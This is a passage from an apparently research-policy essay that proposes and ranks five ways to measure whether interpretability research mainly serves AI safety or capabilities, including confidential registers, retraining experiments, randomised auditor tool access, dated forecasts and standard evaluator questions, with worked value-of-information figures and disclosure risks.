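Studies are also worth less when the decision is already clear. If S had a mean of 7 instead of 2, N would have a mean of 6, and removing 75% of the variance in C would be worth only 0.06 when S and C are independent. So people who are confident about the sign of N will see little reason to fund measurements that others consider urgent.

A funder could replace the invented inputs with ranges given by experts. To find where more evidence would help most, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) suggests varying each input to see which has the greatest effect on the result, or looking for the disagreement between experts that affects the result most. If safety researchers agree about S to within a factor of two but disagree about C by a factor of fifty, the funder could start by measuring C.

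### Five candidate measurements

Researchers could begin any of the following measurements now. They differ a good deal in cost and in who could carry them out.

| Measurement | What it would mainly resolve | Cost | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential register of adoptions | How companies use findings, for safety and for capabilities | Little time per entry, but companies must agree to it | Companies, reporting to a government or other trusted body |
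| Retraining with and without a change | The efficiency gain from one finding | Low for small models, very high for the largest | Universities, or companies for large models |
| Randomised tool access | How much looking inside a model adds to an audit | Low with AI auditors, high with human ones | Companies and outside researchers |
| Dated forecasts | How often developers publicly adopt a finding | Low | Anybody |
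| Standard questions | Uses inside companies, and how much companies hide | Low where evaluators already have access | Outside evaluators |

### A confidential register

The closest existing model for a register is *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). It proposes 14 measures of how far AI is automating AI research and the consequences of that automation, and assesses each one's feasibility and commercial sensitivity. To record AI's part in major decisions, it suggests adding a short survey to companies' existing approval steps, such as the sign-off for a training run.

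A register of interpretability could follow the same steps. Whenever a team approved a new architecture, a change to the training data or the release of a model, someone would record which research findings informed the decision and what effect they had, as in the survey proposed earlier. For most decisions the entry would be "none". If each entry took 20 minutes, a company that made 500 such decisions a year would spend about 170 hours of staff time on the register, a trivial amount for a developer of frontier models.

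Persuading companies to take part is harder. Chan and colleagues rate information about high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive, and recommend that governments develop confidential reporting systems, perhaps with industry-wide totals. They also warn that companies might misreport, for instance by understating automation for fear of government intervention. A company that presents interpretability as safety research could similarly log every safety use and describe capability uses as ordinary engineering.

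An inspector could check for this by randomly sampling decisions for which the company had entered "none" and reading the messages and notes behind them. If interpretability played no part in any of 60 sampled decisions, the inspector could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the "none" entries were wrong. The sample could still miss one very important use, so the inspector should also examine all of the year's largest efficiency gains.

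### Retraining without the finding

The second measurement would test individual interpretability findings the way Gundlach and colleagues tested older innovations, by training models with and without them. The result can depend on model size, as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. Gundlach and colleagues note that some changes might even make small models worse and large ones better. An experiment should therefore use models of several sizes and report whether the gain grows with size.

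Researchers can easily bias a comparison between two models, deliberately or not, by tuning the training settings, such as the learning rate, more carefully for one than for the other. AI researchers long thought that SGD, a simple training algorithm, was inherently worse for Transformers than the newer Adam, but Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that found only a very small gap once SGD had the right settings. A team that wanted an interpretability finding to look powerful could carefully tune the model that used it and neglect the model that didn't. To prevent this, someone with no stake in the result should set the same tuning budget for both models beforehand.

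Even a perfect experiment would measure only how much compute a change saved. It would not show how soon another team would have made the same change, or whether the change had other benefits. For example, some of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved little compute but made training more stable.

### Randomised tool access

A trial that gives half of the auditors access to a model's internals would help estimate S, though it would need 93 independent audits in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70%. The experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues could guide the trial's design.

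Their auditing agent often did not use the tools it had. In two thirds of the audits where it could make the target model continue raw text, it never did. A trial should therefore record how often auditors use a tool as well as whether they have it. Otherwise researchers could conclude that a good tool is useless when auditors simply didn't use it.

The choice of target models is the easiest part of a trial to manipulate. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest kind of target and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest kind, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than plain chat. A firm that sells an auditing tool could choose targets that suit the tool, so an independent group should fix the mixture of targets before the trial. Developers should refine their tools on separate models, which the trial should leave out of its final comparison. Sheshadri and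 colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 targets for this.

### Dated forecasts

Forecasts avoid the hindsight of case studies if someone fixes the list of findings in advance. Every January, for example, a panel could choose the ten most discussed interpretability findings of the past year and thirty others at random. Forecasters would estimate the probability that the developers of a leading open model will credit each finding in their documentation within two years. They would also estimate the probability of safety uses, such as a company reporting that it monitors real traffic with the method. Findings that nobody adopted would stay on the list and count as failures.

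Writing good questions takes skill. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) asked eight AI models to propose questions whose answers should change people's beliefs about 293 future events, then measured how far prediction-market prices moved when each answer became known. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline that measured price movements at random times. Questions that nobody could resolve scored zero, and "Will interpretability prove useful?" would score zero for the same reason.

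Human experts may help produce better questions. Between 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used structured interviews with experts to produce questions about AI risk. It then asked eight superforecasters, who have exceptional forecasting records, how much knowing the answers would help them predict whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The average interview-based question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. This is early evidence, since there were only eight judges and the outcome is distant, but it suggests that a panel should interview engineers and auditors before writing its questions.

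The panel should also consider how likely each answer is. If you give N a 58% chance of being positive, one possible question is whether a company will announce by 2028 that an interpretability finding halved its training costs. A yes would lower your estimate to 10%, but has only a 1% chance. Another question is whether developers will credit such a finding in at least three leading open models. A yes has a 50% chance and would lower your estimate to 48%, while a no would raise it to 68%. The likelihood ratio of a yes is about 12 for the announcement and only 1.5 for the open models. But measured by entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Dai and colleagues use, the question about open models is expected to be four times as informative, because the announcement almost certainly won't happen.

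Forecasts take little effort to collect, but like the existing sources, they can only cover adoption that becomes public. A company could also decide the outcome of a question by announcing a use or staying quiet about it, and if the forecasts involved money, its employees could profit from knowing which it would do.

### Standard questions from outside evaluators

Some evaluators now have enough access to Anthropic and OpenAI to ask about unpublished uses. Companies define categories differently, which makes their own figures hard to compare, and Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations could collect such data with a standard protocol. For interpretability, three questions would go a long way:

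1. Of 50 approved changes to how the company trains its models, drawn at random from the past year, how many relied on an interpretability result?
2. Of the past year's decisions to release, delay or restrict a model, how many would have gone differently without one?
3. How many of these changes and decisions did the company prevent you from examining?

As in the survey, the evaluators should ask the first two questions about another kind of research too, such as work on training data. They should also draw the sample themselves, because a company that chose it could steer them towards its safety teams. A company could still redact the capability uses, but the third question would show how many changes it had blocked. Readers can trust the count much more if a company blocks 2 of the 50 changes than if it blocks 30.

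### Could measuring capability uses spread them?

Publishing a register might itself do harm. If an entry reported that a certain analysis cut the cost of training by 8%, every competitor would know which analysis to read. Publishing the study's results would then increase C, and the entries most important to the estimate would be the most harmful to publish.

Confidential reporting reduces this risk. A government or another trusted body could keep the details private and publish only totals, such as "between 10 and 20 capability uses this year, which together sped up progress by less than a month". A funder doesn't need to know which analysis saved the money. For retraining experiments, researchers could test only changes that are already public.

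Totals protect companies less well when few of them report. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, studied this problem for average salaries, prompted by surveys of the gender pay gap in Boston. If only two people contribute, each can work out the other's salary from the average. The designers of the Boston surveys recommended at least five contributors. Baccarini and colleagues calculated that taking part removes less than 5% of the uncertainty about one person's salary if there are at least five contributors besides that person and the one trying to work it out. Reducing this to 1% takes 24 such contributors.

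There are fewer than 24 frontier AI companies, and repeated reports reveal more than a single one. If five companies report a total of 30 capability uses, and the total rises to 37 when a sixth joins the next report, readers can guess that the sixth had about seven. Publishing wide ranges instead of exact totals would help, as would including smaller developers. A total also reveals much less than a description, because a competitor who learns that a rival had seven capability uses still doesn't know what they were.

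Confidentiality can't prevent the total itself from attracting attention. If the published figure showed that interpretability had saved the industry a lot of compute, companies would assign more people to finding such savings. The funder can subtract this harm from the study's value. If publication would do 0.2 units of harm, a study worth 0.94 would still be worth 0.74, and the funder could avoid most of the harm by receiving the answer privately.

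### Which to run first

The standard questions should come first. They are cheap, they cover both S and C, and they would show whether a larger study of C is likely to succeed. We can calculate the value of this last benefit from the worked example with independent S and C. Suppose a study of C removes 75% of the variance if companies cooperate and 25% if they don't, and that the two cases are equally likely. A funder who must choose one study without knowing whether companies will cooperate should choose C, which is worth 0.67 on average. If the standard questions revealed this beforehand, the funder could study C if companies would cooperate and S if they wouldn't, for an average of 0.78. Finding out is therefore worth 0.11, not counting what the answers reveal about S and C themselves.

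If companies cooperate, the register should be the next measurement, because no other measurement covers unpublished uses across the whole industry every year. If they don't, the funder should turn to randomised tool access, which outsiders can run on open models without anyone's permission. This order assumes that S and C are roughly independent. If they rise and fall together, even a poor study of C may be worth more than a good study of S, and the funder should keep pressing companies for the register.

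Retraining ranks fourth. It measures one finding at a time and can't show who would have made the change anyway, so it is most useful for checking the largest savings found through a register or by an evaluator.

Forecasting would probably resolve the least uncertainty, because it covers only public adoption. It should still start immediately, because it takes few resources and forecasts about 2027 have to be made before the year ends.
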